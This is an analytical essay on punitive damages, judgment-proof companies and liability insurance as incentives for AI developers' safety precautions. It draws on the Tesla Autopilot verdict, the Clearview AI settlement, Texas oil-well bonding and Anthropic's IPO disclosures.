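The U.S. Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Due Process Clause. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a doctor had bought a new car without knowing that BMW had repainted it. An Alabama jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, apparently because BMW had sold about 1,000 such cars. Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million, which the Supreme Court held was still grossly excessive. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. It also said that a higher ratio might be justified when an injury was hard to detect, which fits the economic theory.

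*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) fits the theory less well. A Utah court had upheld $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer for a $1 million harm, partly because the company would face punishment in at most one case in 50,000. Under the formula, that probability would justify a multiplier of 50,000. The Supreme Court said this argument had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. It said that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that when compensation is large, the limit may be one to one.

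In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. The multiplier is hard to reconcile with this rule. If a company injures four people in similar ways but is held liable to only one, a multiplier of four makes it pay in that one case for the injuries to the other three.

In *Exxon v. Baker* (2008), the *Exxon Valdez* case, the Supreme Court limited punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages for cases of that kind under maritime law. This cut the punitive award from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million. The Court chose the one-to-one limit partly because the typical jury award was below that ratio. Typical awards are weak evidence of what deters, but the Court did leave room for higher ratios where misconduct was unlikely to be detected. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla in the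 appeal, lists five federal appeals courts that have applied the one-to-one limit outside maritime law.

For each limit, the table shows the lowest probability of paying damages that the limit can correct for, and what Tesla would owe at that limit if its compensatory damages stayed at $42.6 million.

| Limit | Ratio of punitive to compensatory damages | Multiplier | Lowest q it can correct | Tesla's total payment |
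|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon v. Baker* | 1 | 2 | 50% | $85 million |
| Florida's cap | 3 | 4 | 25% | $170 million |
| The jury's award | 4.7 | 5.7 | 18% | $243 million |
| *State Farm v. Campbell*, highest single-digit ratio | 9 | 10 | 10% | $426 million |

A one-to-one limit would reduce precaution in the $100 million example. With a one-in-four chance of paying $200 million, the developer would minimise its costs by spending $2 million on precaution instead of $4 million.

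#### State caps and the Tesla appeal

Many states set their own limits. Virginia allows no more than $350,000 in punitive damages, which would add almost nothing to a $100 million award. Nebraska does not allow punitive damages. California, where several frontier developers are headquartered, has no general cap.

Florida usually limits punitive damages to three times compensation, and the main dispute over the size of Tesla's award is whether to triple the full compensation or only Tesla's share. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues for using only Tesla's share, which would reduce the punitive damages to $127.7 million. Otherwise, it argues, a company that was 1% at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.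 The Florida Supreme Court used the defendant's share in a 2023 tobacco case, so Tesla has a good chance of winning this point. Tesla also says a pre-trial agreement limits the award to three times compensation, according to Electrek (2026).

Florida's cap on punitive damages has an exception for companies that knowingly cause danger purely for unreasonable financial gain. The Washington Legal Foundation says the plaintiffs waived this exception.

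Tesla's other constitutional argument compares the $200 million with the $21,000 federal civil penalty for an unsafe vehicle. The comparison has some legal weight because it is one of the tests from *Gore*, but a $21,000 penalty would deter very little if a fatal crash costs tens of millions of dollars.

The appeals court could also remove the punitive damages completely. In February 2025, a Florida state court barred them in a suit over another fatal Autopilot crash in 2019 (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). That court held that the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew the system would cause death or serious injury. When Tesla chose its precautions in 2019, it could not have known whether a fatal crash in Florida would lead to $200 million in punitive damages or none.

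#### Insurance for punitive damages

If an insurer pays the punitive damages, their effect on precaution depends on whether the premium falls when the developer takes more precautions. Suppose the developer in the example buys full cover for a flat $10 million a year. Precaution no longer saves it any money, so it won't spend anything on precaution. If the premium is instead $10 million for a developer that takes no precautions but $2 million for one that spends $4 million on them, the developer will spend the $4 million.

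States disagree about whether companies may insure against punitive damages. California and New York generally forbid it when the damages are for a company's own misconduct, and Florida forbids it unless the company is liable only for what someone else did. Some other states allow it, and large companies can buy special policies in Bermuda. A ban makes sense if the damages are meant to punish. Polinsky and Shavell see less reason for one if the damages only correct for a low q, since compensatory damages have the same incentive effect and every state lets companies insure against those.

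### What Tesla changed

Tesla has settled several cases since the verdict. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports two of them, one in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death and one in September over a Tesla that hit a parked fire engine at about 70 miles an hour. If future victims can expect a settlement too, q has risen, and Tesla has more reason to prevent crashes even if an appeals court reduces the Miami award.

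The clearest changes to the product have explanations other than the verdict. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada, leaving basic cruise control as the standard feature. This was five months after the verdict, but one month after California's vehicle regulator threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence because it considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla also wanted more customers to pay for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. Earlier changes came before any jury had found against Tesla. It added camera monitoring in 2021 and stronger warnings in 2023, in a recall of two million cars that the federal safety regulator had pressed for.

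The verdict does not seem to have made Tesla much more open with evidence. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that in October 2025 a Florida state judge penalised the company in another fatal crash case for repeatedly failing to produce documents about vehicle testing. Some of that delay probably came before the verdict.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or apply the cap to Tesla's share, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill that would have restricted punitive damages against makers of driving systems failed in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

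### Whether punitive damages deter

Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations in Environmental and Safety Torts* (1998) is the best-known attempt to measure deterrence. He compared chemical accidents, toxic releases, accidental deaths and insurance premiums in the few states that do not allow punitive damages with those in the rest. If punitive damages deter, the states without them should have worse records. Viscusi found no such difference and concluded that punitive damages had costs but no measurable safety benefit.

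Theodore Eisenberg replied that the comparison could not have detected a realistic effect. Juries award punitive damages in only a small fraction of the cases that plaintiffs win, and accident rates vary between states for many other reasons, such as which industries they have. With only a few states in the comparison group, a modest improvement in safety could not be distinguished from that variation. David Luban objected that punitive damages also express society's condemnation of serious wrongdoing, and so could be justified even if they deterred nothing.

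Eisenberg's criticism is persuasive, and the problem is worse for products sold nationally. A carmaker sells the same model in Nebraska and in Florida. If the risk of punitive damages in Florida leads it to fit better brakes, drivers in Nebraska get them too, and a comparison of the two states would miss the effect. The same is true of an AI model that a developer offers everywhere. Viscusi's study is therefore weak evidence that punitive damages don't deter, but his critics haven't produced good evidence that they do.

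### Liability and innovation

Tesla's supporters say the verdict will make roads more dangerous by discouraging new safety features. The Chamber of Commerce calls it an "innovation tax" and argues that Tesla could have reduced its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance.

Suppose a feature prevents ten crashes a year and causes three, each costing $10 million. Customers receive half of the $100 million benefit, and other road users, who do not pay for the feature, receive the rest. If the company can charge customers the full $50 million and its expected liability equals the $30 million of harm, it will sell the feature. But if courts set damages at twice what the formula recommends, its expected liability rises to $60 million and it will withdraw the feature, even though the feature prevents more crashes than it causes. The Chamber's argument is therefore sound when the multiplier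 is too high, but much weaker when the multiplier only makes up for the cases in which the company escapes liability.

A company can also respond by improving the feature. The Chamber says the precautions the plaintiffs wanted were not customary in 2019. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already had two of them. It worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention.

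In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Michael Moore used data on American manufacturers to study how liability costs affect innovation. Higher liability costs were associated with more spending on product research when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The Washington Legal Foundation quotes a later article in which Viscusi warns that new products with uncertain risks are "especially hard hit" by excessive awards. His warning is consistent with the 1993 results, since the effect depends on how large the liability is.

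Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability had similarly mixed effects on innovation in medicine. Their *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) showed that when states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices. Doctors who are less worried about lawsuits have less reason to buy equipment that makes treatment safer. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examined a case in which liability reduced innovation. Vitek, a small company, had made jaw implants that broke down inside patients. After Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patenting of new implants then fell sharply compared with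 other medical devices.

A developer that sells cheap access to a general-purpose model is in much the same position as DuPont. The developer may earn a few hundred dollars from a start-up that builds a medical tool on the model, but face a claim for millions if the tool injures someone. If it cannot raise its price or check how the start-up uses the model, its cheapest precaution may be to refuse medical customers.

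## Firms that could not pay: Clearview AI and Texas oil producers

A damages multiplier works only if the defendant can pay the multiplied sum. Tesla can easily pay $243 million, but Clearview AI, a New York start-up, faced claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law for many times what the company was worth. In 2023 it agreed to give the people suing it a claim on its future value instead of cash.

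Clearview runs "a search engine for faces" (Hamilton 2026, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*). It copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to measure the faces in them. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The first lawsuits came in January 2020, after *The New York Times* described the company, whose database then held about three billion images. By October 2021 it held ten billion, according to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman's order approving the settlement (*In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Northern District of Illinois). After that approval, the National Law Review put the figure at more than 60 billion.

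The class included almost everyone in the United States whose face had appeared online. The class's lawyers valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024. At $1,000 a person, claims from 225,000 people in Illinois, less than 2% of the state's population, would have exhausted that value. Beyond that point, adding another million Illinois faces to the database would not have increased the amount the company could lose.

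Clearview had much less than $225 million in cash. Wayne Andersen, a retired judge who mediated the talks, concluded that the company could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions". Some of its lenders also held security over its technology, so in a bankruptcy they would have collected before the class.

### A settlement paid in equity

Under the settlement, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. New investors would dilute the stake just as they diluted the founders' shares. The class would collect if Clearview went public, merged with another company or was acquired. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the claim to an outside investor, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. The right to demand revenue would expire at the end of September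 2027.

Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and every other claimant would get one. The lawyers would take 39.1%, leaving about $31.5 million. The settlement's administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, so the average claimant would have received roughly $250 to $485. Most people in the database would have received nothing because they never filed a claim.

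The settlement was severe for a company of Clearview's size. Coleman noted that Facebook settled the same kind of violation for less than 1% of its market value. The Clearview settlement also released Macy's, a much richer department-store chain that had used Clearview, without requiring it to pay. The evidence showed that Macy's had never held the biometric data itself, so the claims against it were weak.

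None of the eight people who originally represented the class accepted the deal. According to the lawyers who negotiated it, the eight had other lawyers, some of whom proposed bankrupting Clearview by continuing to litigate. The negotiating lawyers found four new representatives. Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025 over the objections of 16 class members and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia.

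The Seventh Circuit reversed that approval on July 13, 2026, on procedural grounds. People outside the four favoured states would receive only one share each, and nobody who represented them alone had agreed to this. Hamilton, who wrote the opinion, found nothing wrong in principle with paying victims in equity, since the alternative was a substantial risk of bankruptcy. If the parties reach a similar deal again, the trial judge must find out how much 17% of revenue would be worth. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that the ruling sends the parties back to negotiations.

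### When victims profit from the defendant's growth

Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, the two class members who appealed, argued that it was unfair to make victims' compensation depend on the "continuation and expansion" of the conduct they had sued over. Another objector told the trial court, "I want the bad behavior to be stopped." The Seventh Circuit replied that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated.

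The objectors have a good point about incentives. Suppose a new feature would add $10 million to Clearview's value and cause $30 million of harm. The other owners, with 77% of the company, would gain $7.7 million and launch it. The class would gain $2.3 million from its stake but could not vote against the feature. The settlement master could inspect the accounts and interview managers twice a year, but he could not run the business. A safeguard that reduced the company's value by $5 million would cost the other owners $3.85 million and bring them nothing in return.

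The stake would also do little to discourage the next founder from starting a similar company. A founder who expects to lose 23% of a company will still start it if it will be worth anything, because the founder keeps the other 77%. Damages that rise with the harm can make a harmful business not worth starting, as long as the founder has enough money at risk.

The revenue option is different because it works like a sales tax. If a contract brings in $1 million and costs $900,000 to serve, setting aside 17% of revenue turns a $100,000 profit into a $70,000 loss. Clearview would turn down such contracts as long as it expected to pay the 17%. But it would turn down harmless contracts as readily as harmful ones, and keep the most profitable ones whatever harm they did.

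In bankruptcy the owners would have lost the whole company instead of 23% of it, which would have been a stronger warning to other start-ups. But the victims would probably have received less money, and the secured lenders could have sold the technology to someone else. Lawyers for a class have a duty to the victims they represent and usually take a share of what those victims receive, so they have little reason to choose an outcome that deters more if it pays the victims less.

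The clearest change in Clearview's conduct came from a settlement that paid victims no damages. In 2022 the company settled a separate suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, agreeing to stop giving private companies access to its database except where Illinois's law allowed it. It also agreed not to do business with Illinois government agencies for five years and to let Illinois residents block searches for their faces. A court can enforce these terms even if the company has no money. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states wanted the class settlement to offer everyone in the country at least the same kind of opt-out.

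### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) analyses defendants like Clearview. A company that can lose only what it owns spends too little on preventing a harm larger than its assets. Raising the damages does not make it spend more, because it already could not pay the lower amount.

The table applies this to the earlier $100 million example, with two developers that are both strictly liable. One has $20 million in assets and is certain to be held liable for any harm. The other has $200 million in assets and a one-in-four chance of being held liable, so the court multiplies its damages by four, to $400 million. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

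| Precaution | Total social cost | Cost to the developer with $20 million | Cost to the developer with $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

The developer with $20 million spends nothing on precaution. A 10% chance of losing everything costs it an average of $2 million a year, and the first $2 million of precaution would reduce that by only $1 million. If the harm happens, the victims bear at least $80 million of it.

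The developer with $200 million could pay ordinary compensation twice, but it can pay only half of the multiplied damages. Its expected payment after a harm is therefore $50 million instead of $100 million, and it spends $2 million on precaution, half the right amount. It would need about $267 million in assets for the fourfold multiplier to make it spend $4 million. Multipliers are largest where companies are least likely to be held liable, so defendants owe the most in those cases.

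A company can choose the right precaution even if its assets are worth less than the whole harm. A developer that is certain to be held liable will spend $4 million on precaution once it has about $67 million to lose. Under negligence, $40 million is enough, as in the earlier example of low awards, so that rule has an advantage when defendants have few assets.

Being judgment-proof also leads companies to launch too many products. A developer with $20 million in assets that takes no precautions would launch a product earning $3 million a year, even though the product's expected harm is $10 million, because the developer's own expected loss is only $2 million.

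#### Precaution paid for by creditors

T. Randolph Beard pointed out in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) that the owners of a company close to bankruptcy don't bear the full cost of precaution. If a disaster bankrupts the company, its creditors and victims take whatever money it has left, so money spent on precaution would have gone to them anyway. The owners bear the cost only if no disaster happens.

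This can even lead a judgment-proof company to spend too much on precaution. Suppose a company with $20 million has a 90% chance of causing $21 million of harm, and could reduce that chance to 50% by spending $9 million. That is more than the $8.4 million of expected harm it would prevent, so the spending is not worthwhile. But the owners would keep, on average, $2 million without it (a 10% chance of keeping $20 million) and $5.5 million with it (a 50% chance of keeping $11 million), so they will spend the $9 million.

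The effect almost disappears when harm is unlikely. For the developer in the table with $20 million, Beard's correction lowers the total cost of spending $2 million on precaution from $3 million to $2.9 million, so doing nothing is still cheaper, at $2 million. Beard's argument matters more for a company like Clearview, which could be fairly sure of being sued, but even then it applies only to precautions that cost money in advance. Clearview's main precaution would have been not to collect people's photographs, which would have required its owners to give up the business rather than spend money in advance.

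### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on how much being judgment-proof matters comes from oil and gas producers in Texas. Producers are supposed to plug a well with cement when they stop pumping from it, because an open well can leak into groundwater. Plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs between $20,000 and $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. In the late 1990s, a fifth of the state's producers had revenue of less than $27,000 a year. Such a producer could go out of business and leave its wells to the state.

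In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all oil producers, rather than only some, to post a bond or provide similar security. A bond is an insurer's promise to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer fails to clean up. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price according to the producer's finances and safety record. Careless producers and those with little money therefore had to pay more for a bond, if they could get one.

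In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the rule's effects by using its staggered introduction in Texas. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, and producers could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that already had bonds with that of similar producers that did not need them yet, in the same month and at the same oil price. He also compared Texas with Louisiana to check that nothing else had affected the industry at the same time.

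Many small producers left. The table covers producers already active before 1997 and uses estimates from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Each year runs from March to the following February.

| Share of producers leaving the industry | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
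| All producers | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Others transferred their wells to other operators. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of producers passed to a new operator, compared with 9% in the years around it. For the most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the oil was therefore still produced, but by larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower thinks that this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

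Environmental outcomes improved substantially after the rule. Producers leaving the industry went from abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

The result for abandoned wells is the most convincing. Boomhower found it mainly among small producers, as the theory predicts, and it appeared just when departing producers began to have bonds. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because they cover the whole state and could not be matched reliably to particular companies. Blowouts also began to fall when the law passed, nine months before any producer needed a bond under the new rule. Producers may have started improving their records to get a cheaper bond, or something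 else may have made drilling safer.

These results came partly from some producers taking more care and partly from others leaving the industry. Both reduce harm, but a government that wanted the same improvement from AI developers should expect some of it to come from small companies closing.

The bonds had a surprisingly large effect given how small they were. A producer with 100 wells had to post $250,000, or $2,500 a well, about a tenth of the cost of plugging one. A likely explanation is that even a small bond gives an insurer a reason to examine a company that nobody had examined before. Partial cover can also help in the earlier example of the developer with $20 million. If insurance raised the amount at stake to $50 million, and the premium fell in proportion to the risk, the developer would spend $2 million on precaution instead of nothing.

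### Moving the risk to companies with less to lose

Large companies can also avoid liability by letting small ones do their dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this in industries where workers handled substances that cause disease decades later. A small company can pay out its profits every year and dissolve before anyone falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

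That effect is probably too large to accept as stated. Companies had many other reasons to contract work out in those years, and dangerous industries differ from safe ones in ways that are hard to measure. A count of companies also cannot show whether the small ones were less careful.

A newer study, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026), tracked hundreds of thousands of oil well sales and transfers between 1992 and 2023. Wells changed hands more often as they aged and their revenue fell, and the least valuable wells tended to go to the least valuable companies. After a transfer, wells produced about as much as comparable wells but were less likely to be plugged. Small companies may take on old wells because they can run them more cheaply, but lower running costs alone would not explain the difference in plugging.

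The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) gives the example of Diversified, a company that bought about a quarter of its wells from major producers. Landowners allege that one seller, EQT, sold it idle wells knowing that it could not afford to plug them. Bankruptcy law lets creditors challenge transfers made to cheat them, but usually only for two years, and a well can keep producing a little oil for much longer. Texas's *Natural Resources Code* requires a company that takes over a well to have its own bond or deposit, so some of the liability survives the sale, but the bond limits how much.

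An AI developer could license a risky product to a start-up with few assets, or sell the start-up access to a model and let it build the product. If the law holds only the start-up liable, neither company has much reason to pay for precaution.

#### Parent companies and pollution

A company can achieve much the same result without selling anything, by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary. Shareholders normally risk only the money they have invested, and this limited liability also protects a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about who must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution, the Supreme Court held that the parent is directly liable only if it manages the operations that involve pollution (FindLaw, *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*). A parent that only runs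 the subsidiary's general affairs is not liable unless a court finds grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies.

Some regional appeals courts had previously made it easier to hold parents liable, so the ruling changed the law more in those regions than elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The increase came from the subsidiaries least able to pay, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

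Akey and Appel found that the plants invested less in controlling pollution. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, puts the fall in production-related pollution-control measures at 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel found no evidence that the plants produced more or that companies moved production between them. Their study measures precaution more directly than the Texas study does, because the same plants were doing the same work under a different liability rule. The effect on emissions was modest, perhaps because environmental regulators were still inspecting the plants. AI developers face fewer such regulators.

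Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much stronger association, with 39% more toxic emissions for each extra layer of subsidiaries. It is weaker evidence, since companies may add layers because their plants are dirty.

As a side effect, the *Bestfoods* rule discourages a parent company from sending its own experts to supervise a subsidiary's waste, because doing so could make the parent liable for that waste. Under a similar rule for AI, a large technology company would have a reason to keep its skilled safety team away from a small laboratory it owned.

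### Three remedies

Governments can require companies to hold enough assets to pay damages, require them to buy insurance, or make a richer party liable too. These approaches would affect small AI firms differently, and all are harder to apply to developers that publish their models' weights, because those developers cannot monitor or recall the copies.

#### Minimum assets

Under strict liability, requiring every developer in the $100 million example to hold $67 million would lead all of them to take the right precautions. It would also shut out the developer with $20 million, even if its product were worth having. If the product earned $10 million a year, and the developer spent $4 million of that on precaution and still caused $2 million of expected harm, society would lose $4 million a year by excluding it. Large developers might welcome the rule because it would shut out smaller ones.

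The required amount should depend on how much harm the product could do. A start-up whose software sorts invoices does not need $67 million. But someone has to estimate that harm for each product, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for an oil well of known depth.

For open-weight models, the assets would have to remain available long after release. A company could hold $67 million when it published the weights and spend it the following year, while people continued to use the model. The government could instead require a bond, as Texas does for oil producers. Texas can release the bond once the producer has plugged its wells, but a developer cannot recall published weights, so its bond would have no obvious end date. A fixed period of perhaps five years might be a workable compromise, since newer models would have replaced most old ones by then.

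#### Compulsory insurance

Small companies can afford an insurance premium more easily than a large reserve. If an insurer covers the full $100 million and charges a premium equal to the expected harm, even the developer with $20 million in assets will spend $4 million on precaution and $2 million on the premium.

The developer would not buy this insurance voluntarily. Without insurance, a developer that spent $4 million on precaution would have a 2% chance of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $400,000 a year. The other $1.6 million of the premium would cover harm to victims that the developer could not have paid for. Shavell's analysis therefore leads to compulsory insurance as a possible remedy.

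Compulsory insurance can also create moral hazard if the insurer cannot observe how much precaution the developer takes. A developer with $70 million in assets would spend $4 million on precaution without insurance, but nothing if the law made it buy full cover at a flat price. Trout lists ways for insurers to limit this problem, including deductibles, monitoring and refusing to cover companies that ignore safety standards, but all of them require the insurer to understand the risk.

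Insurers may also refuse to sell cover. Most coal companies must have an insurer guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports that well-capitalised insurers left that market as coal declined. If no insurer will cover a type of AI model, a compulsory insurance rule becomes a ban on it. That is the right result for a product whose harm exceeds its value, but an insurer may also refuse because it has too little data to set a price. Companies can sometimes insure each other instead, as nuclear operators do by pooling part of their liability.

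An insurer covering a hosted model could ask for records of misuse and raise the premium if misuse got worse. For an open-weight model, it would have to base the premium almost entirely on tests done before release, including tests of how easily users can remove the safeguards. The developer may also earn little or nothing from each download, so even an accurate premium could prevent a release whose benefits exceed its harm. Subsidies of the kind Weil proposes could correct this.

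#### Liability for parents, investors and lenders

Making parent companies liable needs no new insurance market, and it would reverse the change that Akey and Appel studied. It would stop a rich developer from putting its riskiest products in a poor subsidiary. An independent start-up has no parent, so the law would have to hold its investors or lenders liable. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should pay, in proportion to their holdings, for harm that exceeds a company's assets. Under that rule, an investor with 10% of the $20 million developer would owe $8 million after a $100 million harm, and so would want to know about its safety work before investing.

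Rohan Pitchford showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) that full liability for lenders can make accidents more likely. Suppose a bank that lends to the developer must pay the $80 million that the developer cannot. If the developer takes no precautions, the bank expects to lose $8 million a year and adds that to the interest. It can collect the extra interest only in the 90% of years without a disaster, so it charges about $8.9 million. The owners then have $11.1 million to lose in a disaster instead of $20 million, so they have even less reason to prevent one.

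The result reverses if the bank can see what precautions the developer takes and charge less interest when it takes more. A venture capital fund with a seat on the board may be able to do that, but a bank with thousands of borrowers probably cannot. In either case, small AI firms would pay more for capital, and some would turn to investors who have little money themselves or live where American courts cannot reach them.

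The effect of parent liability on open-weight models would depend on who releases them. It would prevent a company as large as Meta, which has published the weights of powerful models, from avoiding damages by releasing them through a subsidiary. It would not affect a university group with no rich owner or a foreign laboratory with no assets in the United States. When one of these groups releases a model, the companies that host the weights or sell products built on them may be the only ones with money that a court can reach. Those companies can take some precautions, such as monitoring their customers, but they cannot change what the developer did before release.

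## Anthropic's prospectus and the market for AI liability insurance

Frontier developers have far more money than Clearview or a small oil producer, but they could also cause far more harm. Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned initial public offering on October 26, 2026. The company warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

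Companies selling shares list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over an omitted one. Anthropic listed 90 pages of risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The warning therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But its claim about insurers is easy to compare with what insurers and developers could pay.

### What Anthropic could pay

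According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. In the first half of 2026, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion but reported a loss of about $81 billion, nearly all of it an accounting effect of the company's own rising value. But it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

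The table compares Anthropic's cash with the size of some past disasters and with insurers' resources. The other figures come from Trout and from *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Worldwide cost of the NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | 10 |
| Most insurance that one company can buy | about 20 |
| Anthropic's cash | 131 |
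| Spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers | 1,100 |
| Cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States | 16,000 |

In 2025, Trout thought a sudden liability of $20 billion would not bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could bankrupt many start-ups. Anthropic could now pay such a liability and have $111 billion left, but smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably still could not pay it.

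The size of harm at which Anthropic becomes judgment-proof depends on how likely it is to pay. In the $100 million example, a developer certain to pay needed about $67 million at stake to choose the right precaution. At that ratio, $131 billion is enough for a harm of up to about $196 billion. If Anthropic expected to pay in only one case in four, and courts multiplied damages by four to compensate, $131 billion would be enough for a harm of up to only about $49 billion.

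These are rough figures. Anthropic's shareholders would lose its future profits as well as its cash, which gives them more reason to prevent a disaster. But the victims would have to share the cash with other creditors. If victims and computing suppliers each claimed $200 billion from a bankrupt Anthropic and ranked equally, the victims would get about $65 billion. The company could try to raise more money, but few investors would want to buy into a business that owed that much.

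Anthropic could pay for the damage from an attack like NotPetya several times over. An engineered disease as costly as the coronavirus would be uninsurable, since it would cost more than 14 times the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers combined.

Frontier developers' actual cover is much smaller than the $20 billion maximum. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Trout writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can buy enough because the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against them have deterred insurers. Even $20 billion of cover would add only 15% to what Anthropic can pay from its own cash. Insurance is unlikely to solve the judgment-proof problem for the richest developers, so any safety benefit from it would have to come from what insurers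 require before they sell cover.

#### The copyright settlement

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not pay all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. It leaves open what share insurance did pay, but the share makes little difference to a developer's financial incentive to buy books rather than pirate them. The settlement cost more than 100 times as much per book as buying and scanning would have, so insurers would have had to pay about 99% of it before piracy cost the developer as little as buying. Insurance could weaken the incentive to take a precaution much more when the precaution costs nearly as much as the damages it avoids.

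### When insurance raises precaution

The incentive depends on how the premium changes when the developer takes more care. The table applies the earlier $100 million example to a developer whose insurer covers the whole loss. It shows the developer's combined annual spending on precaution and insurance, in millions of dollars.

| Precaution | Risk-priced premium | Premium that passes on half the saving | Flat premium |
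|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 11.5 | 16 |

As in the earlier examples, the developer spends $4 million on precaution when the premium is fully risk-priced, meaning equal to the expected harm, and nothing when the premium is flat. If the insurer can verify only some of the precautions, and so lowers the premium by half of the reduction in expected harm, the developer spends $2 million.

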